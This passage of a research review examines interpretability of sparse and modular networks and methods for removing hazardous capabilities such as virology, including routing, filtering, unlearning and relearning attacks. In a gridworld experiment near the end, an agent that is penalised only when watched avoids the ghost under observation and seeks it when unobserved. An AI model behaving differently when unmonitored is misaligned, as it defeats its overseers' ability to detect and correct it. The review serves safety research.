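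A routed region should at least shorten the search. In the Wikipedia model, the region contained less than 2 percent of the neurons in each layer, so an inspector interested in biology would know where to start. But those neurons share a residual stream with the rest of the network, and any biology circuit would probably run in and out of the region many times.

### Describing single weights and testing the descriptions

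For label-free training, the most careful test of readability examines single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether a short rule could state when a given weight matters, across all the text a model normally handles. Unlike pruning a circuit, this test doesn't require choosing a task first.

They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and recorded how much its predictions changed at each token. They then gave the most affected passages to a language model, which proposed up to 100 rules written as small programs. A rule might be "the current token is *import* or *from*".

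To score a rule, they zeroed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight zeroed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight works only where rule $f$ holds, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A second number, the inverse, is calculated with the same formula, but the weight is active only where the rule does *not* hold. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse.

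Suppose zeroing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight only where the rule holds reduces that rise to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule doesn't hold reduces the rise to 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.9 here, and the pass mark was 0.75. A rule that covered every token would get a perfect score but explain nothing, so the researchers rejected any rule that held at more than half of all positions.

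The researchers chose each rule on one stretch of text and scored it on other stretches. For the strictest measure, they used ten new stretches and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably above the threshold.

| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | On one new text | Robustly, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
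| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights in the MLP layers. The work's conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These ranges match the column for one new text. The stricter test lowers every figure but makes the sparse models look better by comparison. In Pythia, about half of the apparent differences between weights came from the choice of text, compared with 10 to 15 percent in the sparse models.

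The fairest comparison is between the two story models from Jacob Drori's replication of the work on sparse circuits, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. About 98 percent of the sparse model's weights are zero. If the sampled weights are typical, the sparse model has about 20,000 nonzero weights per million, of which 1,900 have a robust description and 18,100 don't. The dense model has 15,000 per million with a robust description and 985,000 without. An inspector could therefore describe more weights in the dense model, but would be left with more than 50 times as many that lack a robust description.

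Weights with a larger effect on the loss were more likely to pass. Roughly a quarter of the most influential weights in the sparse models passed. The sparse models also had a higher pass rate when the researchers compared weights of similar influence, so the larger effect of each weight in a sparse model doesn't fully explain the gap.

These descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes, which is less than an inspector would want. Most of the rules concern one token or its immediate neighbors, and the researchers saw none that tracked something over a whole passage, such as whether a token is inside an open string. Some weights may fail because their role depends on meaning, which a rule about nearby tokens can't express. The pass rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. They differed by up to about 30 percentage points across the four rule writers the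 researchers tried, although the four tested models stayed in the same order.

The method can give more detail than a coarse label. One neuron in the Python model fires mostly on numbers and could reasonably be labeled "detects digits". Its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Circuits that software finds

A program that searches for circuits needs no human judgment about what looks tidy. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* used such a program on networks that classify handwritten digits, trained with and without the parts of BIMT, to find the circuits that detect circles and straight lines.

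For circles, the program compared the digit 8 with the digit 3, and 6 with 5. It ran the network on a 3, replaced one neuron's activation with the value it had for an 8, and measured how far the output moved toward the output for an 8. This is called activation patching. The neurons in each layer that moved the output furthest formed the circuit. The table shows how far the circuit's raw outputs were from the whole network's (lower is better) and what share of the possible connections the circuit lacked.

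| Training | Output gap, circles | Output gap, lines | Circuit sparsity, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |

BIMT did best on both tasks, but its advantage over plain L1 on lines is well within the margin of error. The search took 94 seconds with BIMT and 95 with no penalty, a difference too small to justify changing how a network is trained. On the set of 3s and 8s, the circle circuits classified 97.0 percent of the images correctly with BIMT and 96.1 percent with L1.

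The sparsity column is weaker evidence than it looks. The program keeps a chosen number of neurons in each layer, so the networks' circuits should have similar numbers of nodes and differ in sparsity only because of how many connections those nodes have, as in the ten-node example. The output gaps also use raw scores, and a penalty on weights may shrink a network's scores along with the gap.

The circuits may not detect circles, either. An 8 has strokes on its left side that a 3 lacks, so a neuron that responds to ink on the left could be mistaken for a circle detector. The paper's author, Jatin Nainani, worries that training for modularity might compress a network until every neuron responds to several unrelated things, which would make even a small circuit hard to understand. He also proposes that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict its outputs under different changes,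 but he measured understanding by output gap and sparsity instead.

A different label-free method keeps all the connections and restricts activity during training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) gave a small model extra weights that determine which neurons and attention units may stay active for each input. In every training step, the model makes one prediction with these restrictions and one without, and training lowers the sum of the two losses. After training, the developer removes the extra weights, leaving an ordinary transformer.

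The researchers ran a circuit-finding program on a task in which the model must work out who receives something, such as completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". The circuit had 79 edges in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in eight versions of the self-ablating model. All these models have the same possible connections after training, so a lower edge count can't be a side effect of deleted weights.

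In another test, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict when the neuron would fire. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.46 for one of the self-ablating models and 0.41 for the ordinary one. This comes closer to testing prediction than counting edges does, but a language model made the predictions, they were about a neuron's activity instead of the tested model's answer, and the improvement was small.

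Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, was 13 to 22 percent higher than in the ordinary model. Ferrao and colleagues also used the same cutoff to find every circuit and did not match the circuits on how well they reproduced their models, so some of the smaller circuits may be less complete.

The paper describes its models as less sparse than the baseline because the sum of the weights' magnitudes rose. But that sum can rise when the nonzero weights get larger, even if just as many weights are zero. The safer conclusion is that a model's circuits can shrink without its weights becoming sparse.

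### A pruned vision transformer

If sparse weights make a network readable, pruning an ordinary trained network should be an easy way to make it readable. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested this on a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned 70 or 90 percent of its weights, retrained the pruned models to recover some accuracy, and compared them with the original. As a control, Zhang put an unpruned copy through the same retraining.

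The wiring became more modular as more weights were removed. Zhang used Filan's clustering score to measure how much more modular each network was than shuffled versions of itself. The difference was 0.27 in the original network, 0.54 with 70 percent of the weights removed, and 1.03 with 90 percent removed.

For each of 100 classes, Zhang then looked for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image belonged to the class. These circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights at 70 percent pruning and about 9 times fewer at 90 percent, close to the ratios of 3.3 and 10 that the formula for $E$ gives if the nodes stay the same.

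The number of nodes in each circuit stayed nearly the same. The average circuit used 15.0 percent of the original model's 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. In the pruned models it used 15.6 to 15.9 percent, which is several hundred nodes more. The circuits also contained a slightly larger share of the surviving weights than before, and different classes shared at least as many nodes as before. In a comparison limited to 70 percent pruning, retraining alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning enlarged them by another 0.58.

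To compare the circuits fairly, Zhang trimmed every circuit for a class until it matched its model's decisions equally well, since a less accurate circuit can be smaller. The rescaling step in each layer can also distort the comparison. When a program freezes most of the nodes, the signal shrinks and the rescaling step amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes can make up for the missing ones. Without a limit on this effect, the circuits in pruned models can look smaller than those in dense ones. Comparing the circuits without these precautions could have led to the opposite conclusion.

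The circuits do seem to identify what a behavior depends on. After Zhang pruned a model by 70 percent without retraining it, its accuracy on American alligators fell from 92 to 48 percent. Restoring only the pruned weights inside the original alligator circuit brought it back to 92 percent. Across all classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93 percent of the damage, measured by the log-probability the model gave to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 percent. But such a circuit can still have 11,000 nodes, which is far too many for anyone to read.

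### Whether training a sparse model is different

A defender of sparse training can reply that pruning comes too late to concentrate a network's computation in few places. Dense training doesn't favor such concentration, and deleting weights afterward doesn't reorganize the computation, but training under a sparsity constraint might. Zhang offers this as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

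Some evidence is consistent with the idea that training under a constraint makes networks easier to inspect. The self-ablating transformers trained this way had smaller circuits than the baseline, although their connections were just as dense. The sparse story model, also trained under a constraint, had more describable weights than its dense counterpart. But neither experiment included a model trained densely and then pruned, so they can't separate the effect of sparse training from the effect of having few weights.

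Yan and colleagues' sparse weight decomposition complicates the reply because it starts from a model that has already finished dense training. At equal loss, its circuits needed fewer edges and units than those from other methods of rewriting a trained model. They also tried exact factorizations into dense matrices, which create new units without removing connections. These did not account for the advantage, so new units alone were apparently not enough, and the sparse connections mattered.

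The important difference may be whether the method can choose new units. Pruning keeps the original units and deletes connections between them, while sparse training and decomposition can both produce units that suit sparse connections. This would explain why Yan's method works after training and Zhang's pruning doesn't, but it is a guess. Yan compared the method with other rewritten models, not with the original neurons, so the result doesn't show that decomposition needs fewer nodes than the original network did.

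According to Zhang, Golechha and colleagues found in a 2025 study that convolutional networks trained for clusterability had smaller circuits for each class, but that their clusters were no more specialized by class. Training a network to be modular may therefore give an inspector less to examine without giving the modules clearer functions.

Zhang's experiment differs from Gao's in more than timing. It used images and pruned at most 90 percent of the weights, compared with up to 99.9 percent in Gao's. Zhang's circuits also had to distinguish one class from 999 others, while Gao's tasks had only two possible tokens. The defender's reply is plausible, but nobody appears to have run the experiment that would show whether it is correct.

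### Whether two models use the same circuit

An inspector can apply findings from a sparse model to a dense one only if the two solve the task in a similar way. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* tested for this similarity in transformers that choose the next step in short logic proofs, one dense and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero.

For each model, the researchers listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share eight heads, the overlap is $8/12 \approx 0.67$. If they share one, it is $1/19 \approx 0.05$. The average was 0.666 on proofs that both models got right, which suggests that the models rely on mostly the same heads.

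But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in their numbered order, which tends to put the same heads on both lists. When the researchers broke ties at random, without changing the models or the extracted circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, against 0.155 for random selection.

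Circuits with low overlap can still be meaningful. In the sparse model, the researchers ablated nodes that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in the circuits for their component simple proofs. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed at 99.5 percent or higher. Comparisons of circuit size were also fairly stable when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented attention differently, but claims that two models share particular parts are much less robust.

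The paper recommends that anyone who reports a circuit state which graph they extracted, the rule and cutoff they used, how they scored parts and broke ties, and what a random selection would have given. Zhang's results suggest also reporting each circuit's size in nodes as well as edges, and how well it reproduces its model.

### What an inspector can read in each kind of network

In a model with a routed virology region, an inspector can record how active the region is during a conversation, or switch it off and see which answers change. They could also apply the certificate idea by training a small decoder to detect virology in the rest of the network. None of these methods would show how the model reasons about a virus.

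In a weight-sparse model, an inspector can choose a behavior they can write a test for and trace it from input to answer. They can also start from a single weight, without a test, and have perhaps a one in ten chance of finding a reliable rule for when that weight matters. So far those rules concern things like digits, keywords and quotation marks. Nobody has shown that an inspector could find a subject as broad as virology this way.

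Connection costs and clustering penalties show an inspector how a network's nodes are grouped, but not what each group is for. Pruning an ordinary model helps the inspector least, because it leaves fewer connections to trace but about as many nodes to explain.

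## How to test removal when the capability was routed by label

Deleting a routed region is quick, but checking whether the capability went with it takes four steps:

1. Ablate the region, and carry out any repair the method calls for, such as the short fine-tuning on ordinary text in Expand, Route, Ablate.
2. Measure the loss on new text from the forget set, on general retain text, and on neighboring subjects such as medicine. The labels on this test text have to be right, even if those on the training text were not.
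3. Measure the same losses on a model trained with data filtering, and on a model trained on everything and then treated with an unlearning method.
4. Run a relearning test on all three models, using the same forget data.

If the labels are complete, the filtered model shows how well a network handles virology when trained on no virology text. It usually does better than one might expect, because much of what a network learns from general text also helps with virology papers. Comparing the routed model with the unlearned model shows whether routing achieves anything beyond what unlearning does, since unlearning is applied after training and takes less compute.

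A further control is to delete the same neurons from a network trained without routing. Cloud and colleagues did this for their story model, and the deletion had a negligible effect. The rise in forget loss in the routed model therefore came from the routing, not simply from losing 64 neurons per layer.

### Why a high forget loss proves little

A damaged model has a high loss on everything. Right after ablation, the virology model's loss had risen on hazardous biology, but it had risen even more on ordinary text. A developer who had looked only at hazardous biology would have counted the model as a success.

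Samples of a model's writing can reveal this kind of damage. Cloud and colleagues gave their story models an opening about a big oak tree. A model trained without forest stories continued in fluent English but described the tree as a person called Bob. The routed model, after ablation, wrote "So one day it got a yummy." Both models would have a high loss on forest stories, but the first seemed to lack information about oak trees, whereas the routed model had trouble forming sentences once the topic came up.

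An average can also hide a few extreme values. Suppose a model gives nine tokens out of ten a probability of 50 percent and the tenth a probability of one in a billion. Its average loss is 2.70, the same as that of a model that gives every token 6.7 percent. Raising the tenth token to just 1 percent brings the average down to 1.08, although the model has learned nothing about the subject. Ablation can push certain words down this far. *Beyond Data Filtering* therefore calibrates most of its models before comparing them, by adding one adjustable number per vocabulary token to the model's final scores and choosing those numbers to minimize

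$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

This removes the part of the forget loss that such a crude correction can fix, and the factor of 100 prevents the correction from harming performance on other text.

The hardest case to detect is a model that still stores the knowledge but no longer uses it. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a common method for removing knowledge after training, seems to produce such models. RMU fine-tunes a finished model so that forget text leads to meaningless activations inside it, while retain text leads to the same activations as before:

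$$\ell = \lVert h(x_f) - r \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activations at a chosen layer, $h_0$ is their values before unlearning, $x_f$ and $x_r$ are forget and retain text, and $r$ is a fixed random vector. In the story experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave $r$ a length of 100 and set $\beta$ to 200. This formula doesn't require the weights to lose what they encode about the subject. If the knowledge is still there, a little fine-tuning may make it usable again, which is why the relearning test is so important.

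Researchers run this fine-tuning test in two ways. Some fine-tune every model on a fixed amount of forget text and compare the losses afterward. Others set a target loss, usually the forget loss of a model trained on all the data, and count how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needs to reach it. The token count is easier to interpret, but it depends heavily on the attacker's choice of text and learning rate.

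### Forest stories with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues compared Expand, Route, Ablate with filtering, RMU and DEMix on the 28-million-parameter story model. They hid the labels of some forest stories and treated those stories as ordinary text. They did at least five training runs for each setting. To test relearning, they fine-tuned on 64 forest stories and recorded the lowest forget loss reached during fine-tuning.

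Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the forget loss more than filtering did, both before and after relearning. But it also raised the loss on the retain set, and more so when more data was routed.

With DEMix, deleting the forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories whenever labels were missing. The general expert had learned from the unlabeled forest stories and from the much larger retain set, and it predicted forest stories better than the forest expert did.

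With complete labels, routing had no such advantage. Filtering resisted relearning best. RMU gave the highest forget loss at first, but relearning reversed most of the increase. The routed model's loss after relearning was higher than RMU's, but the routed model had also been somewhat worse before ablation. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for this, the two methods performed equally well. Applying RMU to the routed model after ablation worked better than either method alone.

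### The virology model

The virology experiment tests whether routing works on a larger network, with 0.7 billion parameters, and a more realistic subject. The model was trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and roughly half of a collection of hazardous biology papers, so its training data included some virology. In the November 2024 version of the paper, the relearning test is 20 training steps on two of the biology papers.

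The 0.18 rise in hazardous-biology loss that remained afterward means the typical probability of the correct token had fallen by about 17 percent, since $e^{-0.18} \approx 0.83$. On ordinary text, it had fallen by about 3 percent.

Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation to check whether the model had merely stopped predicting them. The rise was still 0.17, so the damage extended to the rest of the text.

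This evidence is much weaker than that from the story experiment. An attack that uses two papers is very mild. Cloud and colleagues also did not train a filtered model of the same size for comparison, so a rise of 0.18 might be close to what filtering would achieve or far below it.

### Leakage in larger models

*Beyond Data Filtering* repeated the missing-label test with SGTM on the bilingual stories, hiding the labels of a growing share of the Spanish ones. Filtering quickly became less effective when it missed even a few Spanish stories, while SGTM's forget loss declined slowly. With 1 percent of the stories unlabeled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as thoroughly as a perfect filter would have. The SGTM model's English was slightly worse, with a final loss about equal to the imperfectly filtered model's after 80 percent of its training.

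The researchers also simulated classifiers that make mistakes in both directions. SGTM removed more of the Spanish capability than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 percent of them. In most cases SGTM also had the higher loss on English. Filtering is therefore the better choice for a developer who has a nearly perfect classifier and needs only the version without the capability.

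Leakage fell as models grew. The 64-million-parameter model leaked between 0.5 and 2 percent of the unlabeled Spanish, even with up to 40 percent of the Spanish stories unlabeled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more at every proportion of unlabeled stories. The researchers take this as a sign that the method will work better at larger scale, although their largest model in this test was tiny.

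Longer training may be part of the cause, since the larger models also trained for more steps (33,120 for the largest and 3,989 for the smallest). If most leakage happens early, as in the two-weight network, a longer run would leak a smaller share of its unlabeled text regardless of model size. Developers normally train large models on more data, so they might benefit in either case, but the experiment can't separate the effects of model size and training length.

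### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The labels in the Wikipedia experiment came from a real classifier and already contained many errors, so none were added. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion training tokens. The table gives each method's compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than an ordinary one.

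| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter (drops biology articles) | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter (drops neighboring subjects too) | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than even the strict filter and harmed neighboring subjects much less. The paper reports SGTM's penalty on general subjects as 5 percent in one place and 6 percent in another.

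That figure compares SGTM with a model trained on everything. A developer who has already decided to remove biology is choosing between SGTM and a filter, so a comparison of those two may be more useful. The filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the others, so they trained on more general text in place of the biology. On general subjects, SGTM trails the weak filter by 15 percent of an ordinary model's compute.

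The relearning test trained each model on an even mix of biology and other text, and measured how many biology tokens the model needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The biology articles in the training set contained about 137 million tokens. An attacker would need roughly two thirds of that amount to restore the SGTM model, but only a tenth to restore the RMU model. By this test, deleting the region was about as good as never training on the articles.

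The gap between SGTM and the weak filter is too small to mean much, and it disappeared in a fairer comparison. SGTM started fine-tuning with a higher general loss than the filtered models, which could by itself have slowed relearning. The researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. This time, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, then followed the same curve. The researchers suggest that SGTM had erased some of the biology only superficially and the rest more deeply.

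The results don't seem to be specific to biology. When the researchers routed articles on the military and warfare instead, SGTM again gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining than either filter, though its loss on general subjects was again somewhat higher.

### Measuring removal as a compute ratio

Loss is an awkward unit for comparing models, because the same drop in loss takes far more training late in a run than early on. Roland and colleagues therefore report a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss on one domain after $s$ training steps. Reading the curve backward gives the step at which the ordinary model had any particular loss. If another model ends with loss $\ell_M$ and the ordinary model ends with loss $\ell_0$, then

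$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_M)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)}$$

Suppose the ordinary model reaches a loss of 2.1 on virology at step 6,000 and finishes at step 10,000 with a loss of 2.0. Another model with a virology loss of 2.1 then has a compute ratio of 0.6. The ratio should be at least 1 for anything the developer wants to keep and, ideally, 0 for anything they want to remove.

SGTM's compute penalty is roughly one minus such a ratio. But *Beyond Data Filtering* draws its curve through the final losses of four models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues follow a single model during training, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

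Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories in 48 categories, four of which each had their own module. They compared it with filtering, DEMix and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget. They also tried a branching approach, which trains a model only on the core stories, then adds a low-rank adapter for each of the four categories. The relearning test used 128 short passages from each forgotten category.

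| Method | Core stories | Categories to keep | Categories to forget | Forgotten categories after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A model trained on filtered data scores 0.78 on the categories excluded from its training data, because predicting a children's story takes mostly the same knowledge whatever its subject. A forget ratio of 0.77 is therefore about as low as a developer could hope for without harming the rest of the model, though it looks like a failure in isolation. DEMix has by far the lowest forget ratio in the table but is the worst method, because it never learned to write stories of any kind. Each of its experts has to learn basic English separately, and the experts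 for small categories train on very little text.

In the relearning test, forgetting fell by 0.09 for both GRAM and filtering, and almost disappeared for MaxEnt. GRAM also still worked when the number of categories with their own module rose from 4 to 20. The forgotten categories became slightly easier to predict but remained much harder to predict than the retained ones.

### Four dual-use domains

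The larger GRAM experiment used about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, alongside 16 billion tokens of core text. With complete labels, GRAM again came close to filtering on every measure, and so did branching with adapters. MaxEnt's forgetting again mostly disappeared after fine-tuning.

GRAM did better than the adapters when the researchers switched on several domains at once. Its virology ratio stayed the same with the other three modules on, even though GRAM had never trained with all of them on at the same time. Combining several adapters generally made the model worse.

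The methods differed much more when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, GRAM had a forget ratio of 0.60, while filtering and branching both had 0.85. Filtering and branching treat unlabeled text as core text, so the shared parameters learn virology from every unlabeled virology paper.

This comparison somewhat understates how well filtering can work, because a developer with good labels for half the data could use them to train a classifier and then filter the other half with it. The classifier would miss some papers, but far fewer than a filter that ignores the unlabeled half. The bilingual results suggest that routing would still remove more of the capability than such a filter, though by a smaller margin.

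GRAM saves compute mainly when a developer wants several versions of a model. Filtering needs a separate training run for each combination of domains, so the five versions in this experiment took five times as much compute to train as one GRAM model. GRAM adds at most 10 percent to the MLP parameters that run for each token, and the researchers cut the amount of training text to keep the total compute equal. A developer who wants only one version, with all four domains removed, would save no compute by using GRAM.

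### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology switched on and the other three domains off. They increased the training data in proportion to model size. As the models grew, their forget ratios fell, while the ratios on core text and virology stayed high. GRAM, branching and filtering all followed this pattern closely.

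The likely reason is that a small model spends most of its training learning how sentences work, which it can learn from any text. A large model has more capacity left for the details of a subject, and a model that was never trained on the subject can't learn them from other text. If so, removal should have a larger effect in the largest models, which have more specialized knowledge to remove.

The larger models also appeared to resist relearning better, partly because of how the researchers ran the test. At every model size, they used about half a million tokens from each forgotten domain, which was more than a fifth of the domain's training text for the smallest model but about 0.2 percent for the largest. Roland and colleagues point this out, and they expect an attacker with much more text or compute to recover some of the capability even from a filtered model.

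The results for the two largest model sizes come from one training run per method. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology ratio was higher than the trend predicted, which the researchers attribute to an interaction between the model's size and GRAM's settings. They believe the true value is close to that of filtering. These runs are the best evidence that routing can work beyond small models, but the largest models in use have far more than 5 billion parameters.

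All these tests use loss as a proxy for capability. The SGTM researchers considered their models too small to give meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later stages of training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation. Removal also doesn't stop an attacker from pasting a virology paper into the prompt and asking the model to reason about it. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts that SGTM will be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

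### Entangled capabilities

Two capabilities are entangled if they depend on the same knowledge or skills, as general biology and building a biological weapon do. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any method to separate entangled capabilities cleanly. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing may offer a better trade-off than filtering.

In the Wikipedia results, the weak filter dropped only biology articles, yet the model got 7 percent worse, measured in compute, at medicine, chemistry and the environment. Some of what it would have learned from the biology articles was evidently useful for those subjects.

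SGTM's penalty on the same subjects was 38 percent. Part of the difference is probably accidental damage, but part may be the removal the developer intended. Medical articles contain a lot of biology, which the weak filter left in place, and a model that has lost its knowledge of biology should predict those passages less accurately. A loss averaged over whole articles can't separate the two effects. To separate them, a developer would need to compare the model's performance on medical questions that require biology with its performance on medical questions that don't.

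Even when two capabilities can't be separated, a behavior may still be removable. Cloud and colleagues distinguish the capability to do something from the disposition to do it. For example, a security researcher and a criminal hacker have many of the same skills but use them differently. Removing the disposition to commit crimes would leave those skills in place.

Their gridworld experiment tested something close to this. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The researchers could see which of the two it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. They gave it one expert for the diamond, one for the ghost, and a gate that mixed the experts' outputs. When they saw which object the agent reached, they trained only that object's expert on the episode. They trained both experts on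 unobserved episodes. After training, they switched off the ghost expert.

With 5 percent of squares under observation, the resulting agent did about as well as agents trained by two simpler methods with six times as much observation. One method penalized the agent for reaching the ghost whenever the researchers could see it. That agent learned to avoid the ghost when watched, but when unwatched it went to the ghost if the ghost was closer than the diamond. The other method discarded the unobserved episodes, and its agent never learned the task properly when less than 40 percent of the squares were under observation.

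The routed agent almost never headed for the ghost, but it would walk into the ghost if the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond. The damage from removing a disposition is also harder to repair than the damage from removing a capability, because ordinary fine-tuning after ablation could bring the disposition back. The remaining parts therefore have to behave sensibly as soon as the developer deletes the module. They did in this small grid, but Cloud and colleagues warn that they might not in general.

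### Using labels to suppress learning instead

A developer with labels can also use them to train the whole network away from a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this on medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of a large collection of educational web text, measured in tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical documents in the direction that makes the model's predictions worse. In its simplest form, this step is

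$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{forget}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression, usually 5. Ordinary training would subtract the gradient instead of adding it. Expand, Route, Ablate did something similar in the story model when it reversed the gradient to the original neurons, but DETER has no region in which the subject can collect.

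For the relearning test, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted new PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of whole documents. In this test, the researchers applied RMU to the filtered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
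|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering, and its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than an unfiltered model's. It harmed biology much less than medicine. It adds only one step in 50, so it needs little extra computation. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM only matched filtering in the relearning test, so suppression looks like the stronger method by this measure.

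The advantage was smaller on medical questions than on PubMed text. In a longer attack at the two largest model sizes, DETER models still answered these questions worse than document-filtered models, as intended, but by the end they did no worse than token-filtered models. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and more token filtering at the largest size, so the last row of the table reflects those changes as well as scale.

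The token counts can't be compared with those from the Wikipedia experiment. DETER's best result, 2.09 million tokens, is well below the 13 million that RMU needed there, yet DETER easily beat RMU when Glarou and Jaggi tested both on the same models. One reason for the lower count may be that their attacker trained on PubMed papers and its target was to predict more PubMed papers, so learning the style of medical papers alone would have brought it closer to that target. Their attacker also used whichever learning rate worked fastest.

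Glarou and Jaggi did not compare DETER with a routed model. A developer can keep a routed network's virology region for trusted users, while DETER produces only a model that is bad at medicine. DETER may also depend more than routing on finding the right documents, because any medical text the classifier misses goes into ordinary training, where no region absorbs it and only occasional suppression steps counteract it.

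## How to test removal when modules formed without labels

A developer who routed virology into a region of the network during training knows which neurons to delete. After label-free training, the developer first has to find the part that holds virology, and that search requires examples labeled as virology.

Finding the modules to remove still requires labels, but far fewer. Routing needs labels on a large share of the training text, whereas a search of a finished model may need a few dozen labeled examples, and sometimes only one. The developer can also choose the subject after training, once they know what worries them. However, the examples limit what the search can find. If they are all about influenza, the search may miss herpes. In a routed network, absorption would probably draw some unlabeled herpes text into the region, but nothing comparable happens after training.

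The developer uses half of the examples to find the circuit, cluster or experts to delete, and keeps the other half for testing, because parts that look important on a handful of examples may matter less on new ones. After the deletion, they measure losses and run a relearning test as they would for a routed model. They should also delete the same number of parts at random to see how much harm any deletion would do. Finally, they should repeat the search on an ordinarily trained model to see whether the special training helped.

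### Deleting a circuit from a weight-sparse model

When Gao and colleagues ablated a task's circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed. Ablating larger circuits hurt performance slightly more.

This result wasn't guaranteed. Pruning looks for the smallest set of nodes that can do a task, but a model may contain another set that can also do it. The bracket-counting circuit has a partial backup, a head one layer after the main counting head that does essentially the same thing. Gao and colleagues left this head and other redundant parts out of their simplified diagram, so deleting only the parts shown might leave a working bracket counter. The smallest circuit is the best one to read, but deleting it may not remove the ability. A sensible precaution is to repeat the search on the damaged model until it finds nothing more.

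The published results don't appear to show how ablating one task's circuit affects the other 19 tasks. The closest evidence is the average increase in loss on ordinary Python text when a single node is removed. Removing the query from the string-closing circuit raised the loss by 0.000147 per token. In the model that counts brackets, zeroing one of the nodes that write to the depth channel raised it by 0.004.

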